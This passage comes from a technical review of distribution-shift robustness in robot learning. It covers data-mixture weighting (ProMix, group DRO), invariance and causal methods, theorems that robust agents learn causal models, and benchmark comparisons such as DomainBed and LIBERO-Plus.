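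The final policies had 50 million parameters. For each method, Sima and colleagues trained policies with five random seeds and tested them on 15 tasks with 20 real-robot trials per task. The table gives success rates in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals for the averages.

| Data weights | Average over seven groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 64.1 ± 1.5 | 47.2 |
| Uniform | 68.4 ± 1.2 | 51.4 |
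| Hand-chosen | 70.3 ± 1.3 | 54.6 |
| Re-Mix, reimplemented | 74.8 ± 0.9 | 65.4 |
| ProMix | 76.2 ± 0.7 | 68.5 |
| ProMix without the reference | 72.4 ± 1.1 | 54.2 |
| ProMix without the entropy term | 73.8 ± 1.4 | 48.7 |

ProMix clearly beat uniform weights. Its interval overlaps slightly with Re-Mix's, and Sima and colleagues treat the two as comparable in average success. The Re-Mix result also comes from their own reimplementation.

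The worst group varies by row. With uniform weights it was peg insertion, at 51.4%. ProMix raised peg insertion to 72.3%, and its worst group was either table wiping or mug handling, whose individual results Sima and colleagues do not list. The averages imply that these two groups together fell from about 80.5% with uniform weights to 74.9% with ProMix. They are also the two largest groups, so ProMix appears to have improved the smaller groups partly by doing worse on these two. The same calculation gives 80.2% for the reimplemented Re-Mix, almost no drop from uniform weights.

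Removing the reference model lowered both the average and the worst-group result, even though that version used 50% more steps to find its weights. This supports the argument for excess loss. But the version without the reference model, which uses raw worst-case loss, still beat uniform weights on both measures, so it worked better on these data than the two-dataset example would suggest. It also kept the entropy term, which limited how much weight it could put on noisy groups.

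The computation ProMix saves over Re-Mix depends on the size of the final policy. ProMix needed 11 hours on one graphics processor to find its weights. By the same accounting, Re-Mix would need 16 hours for a policy with 50 million parameters and 192 hours for one with 7 billion. The 11 hours exclude the search for a good entropy setting. Sima and colleagues tried five settings, and if each took a full proxy run, the total would be 43 hours and ProMix would save time only for the larger policy.

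They also used the same weights to train a policy with 15 million parameters and OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion. Across the three sizes, success rates were 7.3% to 11.4% higher, in relative terms, than with uniform weights. OpenVLA had already learned from robot demonstrations, so the weights affected only its additional training.

### What the entropy floor proves

Without a restriction, group DRO can move nearly all the weight to one group. ProMix therefore adds an entropy term to the objective for the weights:

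$$\max_p\;\sum_{g=1}^m p_g\Delta_g+\lambda H(p),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_{g=1}^m p_g\log p_g.$$

The entropy $H$ is highest when all groups have equal weight, and $\lambda$ controls how much this counts. For fixed excess losses, the best weights are proportional to $e^{\Delta_g/\lambda}$. If $G$ is the difference between the largest and smallest excess loss, every group then has a weight of at least

$$p_g\ge\frac{1}{m}e^{-G/\lambda}.$$

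This follows because the smallest term is $e^{\Delta_{\min}/\lambda}$, while the sum of all $m$ terms is at most $m\,e^{\Delta_{\max}/\lambda}$.

ProMix uses $\lambda=0.1$. In the two-dataset example, this gives the noisy dataset A 27% of the weight, above the guaranteed minimum of 18%. With seven groups and a difference of 0.5 between the largest and smallest excess loss, the guaranteed minimum is only about 0.1%. The guarantee rules out a weight of zero but may leave a group with very little data. It applies to the exact solution for fixed losses, whereas the losses change throughout training, and it does not indicate whether the policy will succeed on a robot.

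In the experiment, removing the entropy term reduced the entropy of the learned weights from 1.24 to 0.31, low enough that one group must have held more than 90% of the weight. The worst group's success fell to 48.7%, as one would expect if the other groups had too little data. Yet average success was 73.8%, above the 68.4% for uniform weights, which is surprising for a policy that took over 90% of its training data from one task on one robot. The length of training may partly explain this. The 50-million-parameter policies trained for a million steps with 128 examples per step, so even a group with 1% of the weight supplied more than a million examples, many of them repeats.

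### Mixtures of the listed groups

If a policy's average loss is at most 0.3 on each of seven groups, its overall average loss is at most 0.3 however often each group occurs in use. A designer can estimate the loss on each group from held-out demonstrations. However, the loss measures errors in predicting the demonstrators' actions, and these errors can grow once the policy controls the robot. Re-Mix and ProMix also do not guarantee the lowest possible worst-case loss, because they train the final policy in the ordinary way with fixed group weights. Sagawa and colleagues show that for neural networks, there may be no weights that make ordinary training produce the robust solution.

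The protection also depends on how the designer divides the data into groups. Suppose a laboratory recorded 100 demonstrations, and in 95 of them the lamp stood on the same side as the cup. A policy that always reaches towards the lamp fails on the other five. If all 100 demonstrations form one group, its failure rate is only 5%, so group DRO gives it little weight. Group DRO will raise the weight of the five if they form their own group, because the failure rate there is 100%. To separate them, someone first has to suspect that the policy might rely on the lamp and record the lamp's position. Sagawa and colleagues likewise formed a separate group for each combination of label and suspected spurious feature.

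Dividing the data as finely as possible can also fail. Xie and colleagues warn that with very small groups, DRO can put all its weight on a few of the worst examples. In robot data, these might be demonstrations in which the operator made a mistake.

In the seven ProMix groups, all the door-opening episodes come from one type of robot and all the drawer-opening episodes from another. Every mixture preserves that pairing, so the groups cannot be used to test whether a policy confuses the task with the robot. Policies learn shortcuts in the same way when each task in a mixed dataset has its own camera angle. Reweighting also cannot add missing robots, rooms or objects, because anything absent from all the groups has zero probability in every mixture.

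## How invariance, causal models and robustness are related

Group DRO protects a policy only against mixtures of the groups in its training data, while invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and causal methods aim for policies that work in kitchens unlike any in the data. The approaches are still closely related, because a causal predictor solves a worst-case problem with a very large uncertainty set, and an agent that performs well under enough different shifts must have learned the equivalent of a causal model.

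### Why worst-case training interpolates

Arjovsky and colleagues compare IRM with training that minimises

$$R^{\text{rob}}(f)=\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\big(R^e(f)-r_e\big),$$

where $r_e$ is a fixed baseline that stops noisy environments from dominating. They show that, under regularity conditions, there are weights $\lambda_e\ge0$ for which any minimiser is a stationary point of $\sum_e\lambda_eR^e(f)$. In other words, small changes to the predictor leave this weighted sum unchanged to first order.

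This follows from rewriting the problem as minimising a number $t$ subject to $R^e(f)-r_e\le t$ in every environment. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for a constrained minimum give each constraint a weight $\lambda_e$. The weights add up to 1, the weighted gradients of the risks add up to zero, and only environments that attain the maximum have positive weight. The baselines $r_e$ are constants, so they affect the weights but contribute no gradient.

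In the cup task, the two training kitchens had variances of 10 and 20 cm². Any weighted average of their risks equals the risk in a kitchen with some variance $\bar\sigma^2$ between 10 and 20. The best rule there gives the shadow a weight of $\bar\sigma^2/(\bar\sigma^2+1)$, which is between 10/11 and 20/21. With zero baselines, worst-case training gives a weight of 20/21, which is higher than ERM's 15/16. If the baseline is the variance of the target, the weight is 10/11. No baseline brings the weight to zero, so all of these rules fail when someone moves the lamp.

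Arjovsky and colleagues conclude that robust training interpolates between environments, while IRM extrapolates. In this example, though, a larger variance alone is harmless. At a variance of 100, the rule that puts a weight of 20/21 on the shadow has a mean squared error of 1.1, compared with 100 for the invariant rule. The invariant rule is better only if the variance falls below about 0.91 or the relation between grasp and shadow changes.

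The proposition requires differentiable risks. This excludes failure rates, which jump as the policy changes, and can exclude networks with ReLU units. Its other condition, a constraint qualification, holds when there are finitely many environments and the parameters are unconstrained, because raising $t$ loosens every constraint. The stationary point minimises the weighted sum if the risks are convex, but for a neural network it may be a saddle point, so ordinary training on the same weighted sum could end up somewhere else.

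### Causal prediction and anchor regression

Robust training can extrapolate if its uncertainty set contains more than mixtures. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, consider a linear causal model and let $\mathcal{F}$ contain every intervention on the inputs $X$, however strong, that leaves the target's own assignment alone. The causal coefficients are then the worst-case solution:

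$$b_{\text{causal}}=\arg\min_b\max_{F\in\mathcal{F}}\mathbb{E}_F\big[(Y-X^\top b)^2\big].$$

As in the cup task, a strong enough intervention on the inputs can make the error of any other linear rule arbitrarily large. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) credits this view of causality as distributional robustness to earlier work, including a 2018 paper by Meinshausen.

Real shifts are rarely unlimited, so Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose a compromise. It uses an anchor $A$, a variable that influences the others but that none of them influences, such as the laboratory that recorded a demonstration. If $r_b=Y-X^\top b$ is the prediction error, anchor regression solves

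$$\min_b\;\mathbb{E}\big[(r_b-\mathbb{E}[r_b\mid A])^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[r_b\mid A]^2\big].$$

The first term measures how much the errors vary within a laboratory, and the second measures how far each laboratory's average error is from zero. At $\gamma=1$ this is ordinary least squares. As $\gamma$ grows, the solution approaches the causal coefficients, provided that the anchor affects the target only through the inputs and moves the inputs in enough ways to identify their effects. We can compute the solution by multiplying each laboratory's averages by $\sqrt\gamma$, leaving the deviations from those averages unchanged, and running ordinary least squares.

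For linear models, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this objective equals the worst mean squared error over a set of shifts. These shifts are in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data, and are up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times as strong. This remains true if the anchor also affects the target directly, although the method then no longer recovers the causal coefficients.

As an example, suppose that a policy predicts the grip force $Y$ from a cup's weight $X$. A fuller cup weighs more, and demonstrators also grip it more firmly to avoid a spill, but no sensor records how full it is. Call this hidden variable $H$. One laboratory uses heavy cups ($A=1$) and the other light ones ($A=-1$). In suitable units, with every variable measured from its average,

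$$X:=A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y:=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y,$$

where $H$ and the noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The equations come from Rothenhäusler and colleagues. The table gives the mean squared error in a new kitchen where $A$ has the constant value $t$.

| Rule | Coefficient on weight | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor regression, $\gamma=0$ | 2.00 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 19.0 |
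| Ordinary least squares, $\gamma=1$ | 1.67 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma=5$ | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Causal coefficient | 1.00 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal rule performs worse than ordinary least squares until the shift is twice as large as in training, because it does not use the fact that a heavy cup is probably full. Anchor regression with $\gamma=5$ performs better than the causal rule up to a shift of about 3.5.

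The causal rule can also have a larger error than ordinary least squares under arbitrarily strong shifts if the shifts affect something other than the inputs. If the cups in the new kitchen are fuller by $s$, the causal rule's error is $4s^2+5$, while that of ordinary least squares is about $1.8s^2+3.2$, which is smaller for every $s$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show the same pattern in a similar example with a shifted hidden variable.

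Choosing $\gamma$, like choosing the radius of an uncertainty set, requires guessing how large the shifts will be. The directions of the shifts come from the training data, so if the lamp stood in the same place in every laboratory, no value of $\gamma$ protects against moving it.

### Risk extrapolation

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, extend group DRO by allowing negative weights. With $m$ environments, their objective is

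$$\max_{\sum_e\lambda_e=1,\;\lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}\;\sum_{e=1}^m\lambda_eR_e(\theta).$$

Setting $\lambda_{\min}=0$ gives group DRO, and a negative value also covers environments beyond the training range. In Colored MNIST, for example, colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but 10% of the time in the test environment. No mixture of the training environments gives 10%, but weights of 8 and $-7$ do, since $8\times0.8-7\times0.9=0.1$. The expected loss of any fixed classifier in the test environment is the same weighted combination of its expected losses in the training environments.

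Some of these combinations are impossible as environments. For example, weights of $-7$ and 8 would make colour match the label in 160% of images. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation can produce negative probabilities.

As $\lambda_{\min}$ falls, the objective forces the risks in all environments to become equal. Krueger and colleagues found it simpler and more effective to penalise their variance directly:

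$$\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big)+\sum_{e=1}^mR_e(\theta).$$

On Colored MNIST, the variance penalty reached 68.7% test accuracy, compared with 66.9% for IRM and 22.3% for group DRO. The comparison reused IRM's settings, which had been chosen by a search on the test set. In harder versions of the task, the training environments also differed in how often certain digits or shades appeared. Krueger and colleagues tried 340 random settings for each degree of difference. When the difference was large, IRM never beat guessing, and the variance penalty did so in only 2% to 24% of trials, depending on the version of the task.

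They also prove that equal risks can identify causes. In a linear model, suppose the training environments include three interventions on each input, each fixing that input at a different constant. If a predictor has the same mean squared error in all of them, its coefficients are the causal ones. If a coefficient were wrong, the error would be a quadratic function of the constant, and a quadratic cannot take the same value at three different points. Ten inputs would therefore need 30 interventions.

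The theorem assumes that the target is equally noisy everywhere. The cup task violates this assumption, and there the variance penalty leads to exactly the wrong rule. If the prediction is $a$ times the cup's position plus $b$ times the shadow's position, the two kitchens' risks differ by

$$10\big[(a+b-1)^2+(b-1)^2\big].$$

This is zero only for $a=0$ and $b=1$, so a large penalty makes the policy copy the shadow and ignore the cup. The correct rule has risks of 10 and 20, and the penalty treats this difference as a failure of invariance. Krueger and colleagues also report poor results when the noise differs between environments, where IRM does well.

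In reinforcement learning, both the states the agent visits and the amount of noise can vary. Krueger and colleagues compared risk extrapolation with IRM and ordinary training on a simulated walking robot and a simulated finger that spins an object, after adding spurious features to the observations. Risk extrapolation outperformed both over ten runs. The settings were tuned on a third task, swinging up a pole on a cart, so the advantage did not depend on tuning to the two tested tasks. Two simulated tasks provide little evidence about physical robots.

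### What a robust agent must have learned

The results so far start from a causal model or an invariance and derive robustness. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a converse. Their theorem has four main premises:

- A causal model describes the environment and includes all common causes of its variables, although the agent may observe only some of them.
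- The agent's decision does not change any environment variable that affects its score. They call such a task "unmediated".
- The best decision depends on the distribution of the environment variables.
- The agent chooses well under every mixture of local interventions. A local intervention changes one variable by a rule that ignores the others, such as fixing it at a value or shifting it by 5 cm.

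The agent receives a description of each shift, which makes its task easier than adapting to unknown shifts. An agent that adapts to unknown shifts must therefore know at least as much. If the agent's decisions are optimal, they are enough to identify the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that directly or indirectly affect the score, except in finely tuned cases.

Richens and Everitt extract the model by finding the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a robot chooses between a firm grip, which scores 1 on a wet cup and 0 on a dry one, and a gentle grip, which does the reverse. It cannot see whether the cup is wet, so it should grip firmly whenever the probability of a wet cup exceeds 1/2. An experimenter wants to know the probability $p$ that a cup is wet after someone has switched on the dishwasher.

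The experimenter tells the robot that with probability $q$ someone dries the cup, and otherwise someone switches on the dishwasher and leaves the cup alone. The cup is then wet with probability $(1-q)p$, where $p$ is the probability that it is wet in the second case. If the robot changes from a firm to a gentle grip at $q=0.375$, then $0.625p=0.5$ and $p=0.8$. A similar series of questions with the dishwasher off might give 0.1. Since switching the dishwasher on or off changes the probability, the dishwasher must be a cause of wet cups.

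An agent with some regret, meaning that its average score falls short of the best achievable, yields a less exact model. If the robot may lose up to 0.1 points, it can switch grips at any chance of a wet cup between 45% and 55%, so the estimate of $p$ can be anything from 0.73 to 0.89. Richens and Everitt prove that for small regret the error grows in proportion to the regret, and that weak causal links may go undetected. They also prove that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions when the shift is known.

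The theorem implies a limit on what a policy can learn from training data. Suppose the dishwasher runs on 30% of days and 31% of all cups are wet. The recorded data fit both a model in which the dishwasher wets the cups and one in which people run it because cups are wet. If someone switches it on regardless of the cups, a firm grip is best under the first model and a gentle one under the second. No algorithm can reliably choose between the two grips from these recordings without further assumptions, so a lack of identifiability also rules out a guarantee of robustness.

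A robot that performs well in a few kitchens does not satisfy the last premise. If it grips firmly when the dishwasher is on and gently when it is off, we can infer that the dishwasher matters, but we learn only that $p$ is above 1/2. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to reveal some causal knowledge, but not the whole model. Current systems may lack this more limited robustness too. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a platform for testing models that predict the effects of actions, reports that planning success fell sharply for most models even under mild perturbations.

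### Robots whose actions change the scene

The theorem assumes that the robot's action does not change the variables that determine its score. Choosing a grip fits this assumption because the grip's immediate result can be part of the score itself. Pushing a cup across the counter violates it because each push changes the position that determines the score. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proof. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a later paper, states this extension in its title. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) shows how an agent with a causal model can plan under an unknown shift by tracking probabilities for both the state and the shift.

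Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a different theorem for agents whose actions change the state. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed transition probabilities, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent receives goals made of up to $n$ steps, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines every transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

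$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If a grasp slips 20% of the time and $\delta=0.1$, the bound is 0.19 for goals of 11 steps and 0.06 for goals of 101 steps. The first bound is almost as large as the slip probability.

The extraction again uses either-or choices. For example, an experimenter could ask the robot to grasp a cup 100 times and commit, through its first action, to either "at most $k$ slips" or "more than $k$ slips". If the robot starts to choose "at most $k$" when $k$ reaches 20, the slip probability is about 0.2. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain such a model, because a policy can be optimal for those goals whatever the transition probabilities are.

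The theorem by Richens and colleagues requires competence on every goal in a set, but good average performance may be enough in practice. In a small simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered the transitions with a low average error from agents that failed completely on some goals.

This theorem covers multi-step tasks but not a move to a new kitchen, because it assumes fixed transition probabilities. It also does not recover the full causal graph. If the lamp and its shadow always move within the same step, the transition probabilities do not show which one causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. The other premises are also hard for a robot to meet, since a camera does not show the whole state and a broken cup stays broken.

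*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes some of these premises. The agent may choose actions at random, and its regret needs to be low only on average over the test goals. The bound on the model's average error then has two terms. One shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, and the other is proportional to the average regret and does not shrink with longer goals.

Nayebi shows that when the agent cannot see the full state, good performance no longer guarantees a recoverable transition model, because different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations. The agent must still have a memory that distinguishes histories with different consequences for the tested tasks. For example, a robot that does well on tasks where a cup slipping earlier affects the next grasp must remember the slip in some form. If none of the tasks depends on the slip, the theorem does not require the robot to remember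 it.

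## Comparison with more varied data and plain training

Someone who wants a robot to work in new kitchens can add an invariance penalty, learn a causal model or train for the worst case. They can also record demonstrations in more kitchens and train in the ordinary way. In large comparisons on image classification, ordinary training has been hard to outperform. There are few direct comparisons for robots, but varied data have produced some of the clearest gains.

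### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of methods for generalising to new environments, but had tested them with different networks, datasets and amounts of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a test suite that runs every method under the same conditions. Both had co-written the paper that introduced IRM.

DomainBed contains seven image collections, including Colored MNIST. One of the others, PACS, shows seven kinds of object as photos, art, cartoons and sketches. Each environment takes a turn as the test set while the methods train on the rest. For every method and test environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings, and they repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They compared three ways of choosing among the settings:

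- Training-environment validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on images set aside from the training environments.
- Leave-one-out validation trains without one of the training environments, tests on it, repeats this for each of them, and picks the settings with the best average.
- Oracle selection uses images from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it for comparison but do not consider it a valid method.

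The table gives the average test accuracy over the seven collections, in per cent.

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| Leave-one-out validation | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 |

None of the eight alternatives to ERM beat its average by more than one point under any model-selection rule. With training-environment validation, IRM and group DRO fell behind ERM mostly because of one collection, DomainNet, where ERM reached 41.2%, IRM 35.7% and group DRO 33.7%. On the other six collections, IRM and group DRO trailed ERM by an average of only 0.2 and 0.4 points respectively.

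ERM also beat the best published results on four of the collections, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% compared with 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, and note that some competing methods might improve with the same changes. The augmentation included random crops, colour changes and occasional conversion to greyscale, so even ordinary training taught the networks to ignore some irrelevant variation. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed's main finding was that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation.

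### Choosing settings without test data

On Colored MNIST, the gap between IRM and ERM depends on the selection rule. IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5% with oracle selection, but with training-environment validation they reached 51.8% and 52.0%. Without Colored MNIST, IRM's small lead in the oracle row of the table would become a 1.8-point deficit.

These averages are higher than ERM's 17% in the original experiment because each of the three environments is used once as the test set, and colour is misleading only when the test set is the environment with reversed colours. A method that learned shape in the other two cases and colour in that one would average about $(75+75+10)/3\approx53\%$.

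When the reversed environment is hidden, a model that uses only colour scores 85% on the validation images, while one that uses only shape scores at most 75%. Choosing settings by training-environment validation therefore rules out the IRM settings that made the model ignore colour. Leave-one-out validation has the same problem, because colour still matches 80% of the labels in the less favourable training environment. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) also reports that models with high validation accuracy often did poorly on the test set, and suggests that spurious correlations in the validation data are a major reason.

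A method's performance therefore also depends on the assumption that the data used to choose its settings resemble the new environment closely enough. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete if it does not specify how to choose its settings. This problem especially affects IRM because its penalty weight can be too small or too large.

Selection takes more work for robots because comparing 20 settings with 50 trials each requires 1,000 physical trials. Kitchens used for these trials also no longer count as unseen. Computing validation loss on recorded demonstrations requires no new trials, but selecting by it would favour the driving policy that brakes when the brake light is on. The designer can instead reserve a few kitchens for selection, but this helps only if they differ from the training kitchens in the ways that future kitchens will.

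### What later benchmarks changed

DomainBed's results could mean that spurious features do little harm in practice, or that its test sets rarely expose the harm. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the new ones, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". They show that this pattern should not be strong when a shift reliably reveals dependence on spurious features. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), many of the datasets the researchers examined from DomainBed and WILDS, another benchmark suite, show the pattern.

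In the cup task, if the lamp stands in its usual place in every test kitchen, the policy that relies on the shadow has a mean squared error below 1 cm², while the invariant policy's error is between 10 and 20 cm². A benchmark made of such kitchens would rank ERM first without testing what happens when someone moves the lamp.

Averages can also hide failures within a test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched common benchmarks for groups of test images on which models with higher accuracy in training conditions did worse. Some of the groups they found made up more than half of the test set.

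IRM has done better when the test data reverse a correlation seen in training. In a version of Colored MNIST, *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports worst-case risks of about 0.95 for ERM, 0.90 for group DRO and 0.65 for IRM. If these are error rates on the usual two-class task, IRM still did worse than random guessing, which would have an error rate of about 0.5.

Average accuracy is an especially poor test of worst-case training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* points out that five of DomainBed's datasets have only four or six environments each, too few to meaningfully compare performance in the worst environments.

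Pretraining has also changed the comparison. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) used a network already trained to match images with text from the web. They measured how well it matched each DomainBed image to the correct label before any further training, then split the images into well-matched and poorly matched groups. The table gives average percentage accuracy over five collections.

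| Method | Well matched | Poorly matched | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network, no further training | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL, which matches feature statistics across environments | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| CLIPood, which stays close to the pretrained network | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Training that includes the test environment | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

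ERM made the pretrained network worse on average, and the invariance method CORAL did slightly worse than ERM. The methods that improved most on ERM kept the network close to its pretrained state, averaged its weights during training, or did both. On poorly matched images, even the best combination reached only 57.2%, so these methods benefited mainly from what the network had already learned. Teterwak and colleagues did not test IRM or group DRO. Pretraining also makes it harder to know whether a test environment is new, because data collected from the web may already include it, as Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) note in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*.

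Results from 2026 follow a similar pattern. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists PACS averages of 83.8% for ERM and 81.1% for IRM, although some newer methods reach about 86%. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a causal method improved accuracy on three collections by 2.1 to 4.2 points when the pretrained network was frozen. When the whole network could be trained, it scored 95.0% on PACS photos, against 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM, over three seeds. Photos resemble the pretraining images, so this test left little room for any method to improve.

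ERM has a clearer disadvantage when the correct output for the same input differs between environments. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that training on pooled data is then suboptimal and that using information about the environment gives better predictions. If one household wants cups held by the handle and another by the rim, a policy needs information that distinguishes the two households, and removing all of it would make the task impossible.

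### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation changes the training data instead of the objective. In each simulated episode, a program draws the lighting, textures, camera position or other conditions $\xi$ from a chosen distribution $p$. Training then minimises the average risk:

$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[R^\xi(\pi)\big].$$

If the program draws a nuisance independently of the task, the nuisance cannot predict the right action. In the cup task, suppose that the lamp moves at random between episodes and shifts the shadow by an amount with mean zero and variance $v$. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two kitchens then gives the shadow a weight of

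$$\frac{15}{16+v}.$$

If the random shifts have a standard deviation of 10 cm, moving the shadow by 50 cm makes the arm miss by 6.5 cm instead of about 47 cm. With a standard deviation of 50 cm, the arm misses by only 0.3 cm, so the policy learns to ignore the shadow almost completely, without a penalty or environment labels. This would not work if the program always placed the lamp near the cup, because the lamp's position would then help predict the grasp.

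Domain randomisation minimises average error, so it can produce a policy that performs poorly in some conditions. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two rules. One has an error of 0.3 in every environment, while the other has an error of 0 in half of them and 0.5 in the rest. Average-case training picks the second rule, whose average error is 0.25, while worst-case training picks the first. Training on more environments in the same proportions would not change either choice.

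Randomising the dynamics is different, because the right action may depend on them. If the policy's observations and memory don't show whether the cup it is holding is heavy or fragile, training on both kinds produces a compromise behaviour that may suit neither.

### More homes and objects

Data from real homes can include conditions that a simulator's programmers left out, which randomising the simulator cannot supply. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin, Hu and colleagues measured how the number of training environments and objects affects the performance of real robots. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations, using up to 32 environments and 32 objects per task, and ran more than 15,000 robot trials.

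Performance in new environments and with new objects roughly followed a power law. If $s$ is the score on a scale from 0 to 1 and $N$ is the number of training environments or objects, then

$$1-s\approx\beta N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are fitted to each task. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for instance, four times as many environments would halve the distance to a perfect score. Adding demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. Using these results, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for policies on two further tasks to succeed about 90% of the time with new objects in new places.

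In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence trained a broader policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, on data from mobile robots in about 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. The robot could then carry out long tasks, such as cleaning a kitchen or bedroom, in homes outside the training data. Performance improved as the number of training homes grew, and with about 100 homes it came close to that of a comparison model trained on data from the test homes.

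These studies show that ordinary imitation learning can generalise well when the training data is varied enough, but not whether an invariance penalty or worst-case training would have improved the policies further on the same data.

### Perturbations that still defeat current policies

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm on which most recent policies succeed more than 95% of the time. LIBERO-Plus (Fei and others, 2025) changes these tasks in seven ways to create 10,030 variants. In *Copper-Policy*, Feng, Feng and colleagues (2026) report results for their own policy and six others. The table gives success rates in per cent for five of these policies, and its last column gives the best result among all seven.

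| Change | $\pi_{0.5}$ | Cosmos Policy | Copper-Policy | X-VLA | Fast-WAM | Best of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original LIBERO) | 96.9 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| Camera position | 75.4 | 75.8 | 78.7 | 23.4 | 16.4 | 78.7 |
| Robot's starting position | 77.5 | 63.3 | 73.7 | 89.7 | 44.5 | 89.7 |
| Wording of the instruction | 85.6 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 75.7 | 68.9 | 88.1 |
| Lighting | 96.9 | 96.5 | 95.3 | 88.2 | 78.2 | 96.9 |
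| Background | 94.6 | 88.9 | 84.2 | 96.0 | 53.7 | 96.0 |
| Image noise | 89.7 | 92.7 | 94.4 | 62.7 | 37.7 | 94.4 |
| Object layout | 85.7 | 82.2 | 76.5 | 71.8 | 60.7 | 85.7 |
| All changes | 85.7 | 82.2 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 51.5 | 85.7 |

The policies perform almost equally well on the original tasks. Changed lighting causes the strongest ones little trouble, but a new camera position reduces every policy's success rate below 79%. Robustness to one change does not imply robustness to another, as X-VLA copes best with new backgrounds and starting positions but fails in more than three quarters of the tasks with a moved camera. Feng and colleagues took the results for the other policies from earlier publications, so small differences may reflect different test procedures.

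Policies have more trouble when several parts of a scene change at once. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark with 50 two-armed tasks, Feng and colleagues compare policies trained in plain scenes, testing them both in plain scenes and in scenes with random layouts, extra objects, backgrounds and lighting. Copper-Policy and $\pi_{0.5}$ both succeed in about 71% of plain scenes, but in the random ones Copper-Policy succeeds in only 13% and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 46%. Fast-WAM falls from 78% to 2%. Of these three, only $\pi_{0.5}$ had earlier training on robot data, which may explain its advantage. But GalaxeaVLA also had such training and still falls from 63% to 13%, so the training is not enough by itself.

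Copper-Policy learns a compact description of the scene by predicting how that description will change as the task progresses, without an invariance penalty or DRO. The kind of image change that has occurred can still be identified from the description with 99.8% accuracy, whereas many invariance methods try to remove such information. But prediction reduces the overlap between the directions in which the description shifts when the image changes and those in which it shifts as the task progresses, from 0.80 to 0.19.

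This separation may help the policy ignore nuisances while still representing them. The evidence from LIBERO-Plus is weak, because removing the prediction objective lowers success only from 80.9% to 79.1%. On three real-robot tasks without deliberate visual changes, removing it lowers the average score from 96.3 to 43.3 out of 100, so the objective seems to help with more than robustness to new images.

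### Comparisons on the same robot task

Few experiments compare special training objectives with more varied data on the same robot task. Chen and colleagues tested Causal-ACT on a simulated cube transfer task, where ordinary training on more varied scenes beat the causal search by nine percentage points over three training runs, although some of those scenes also resembled the test. In Ren and Majumdar's grasping experiment, training on adversarial objects beat domain randomisation by two or three objects out of 40, also over three runs.

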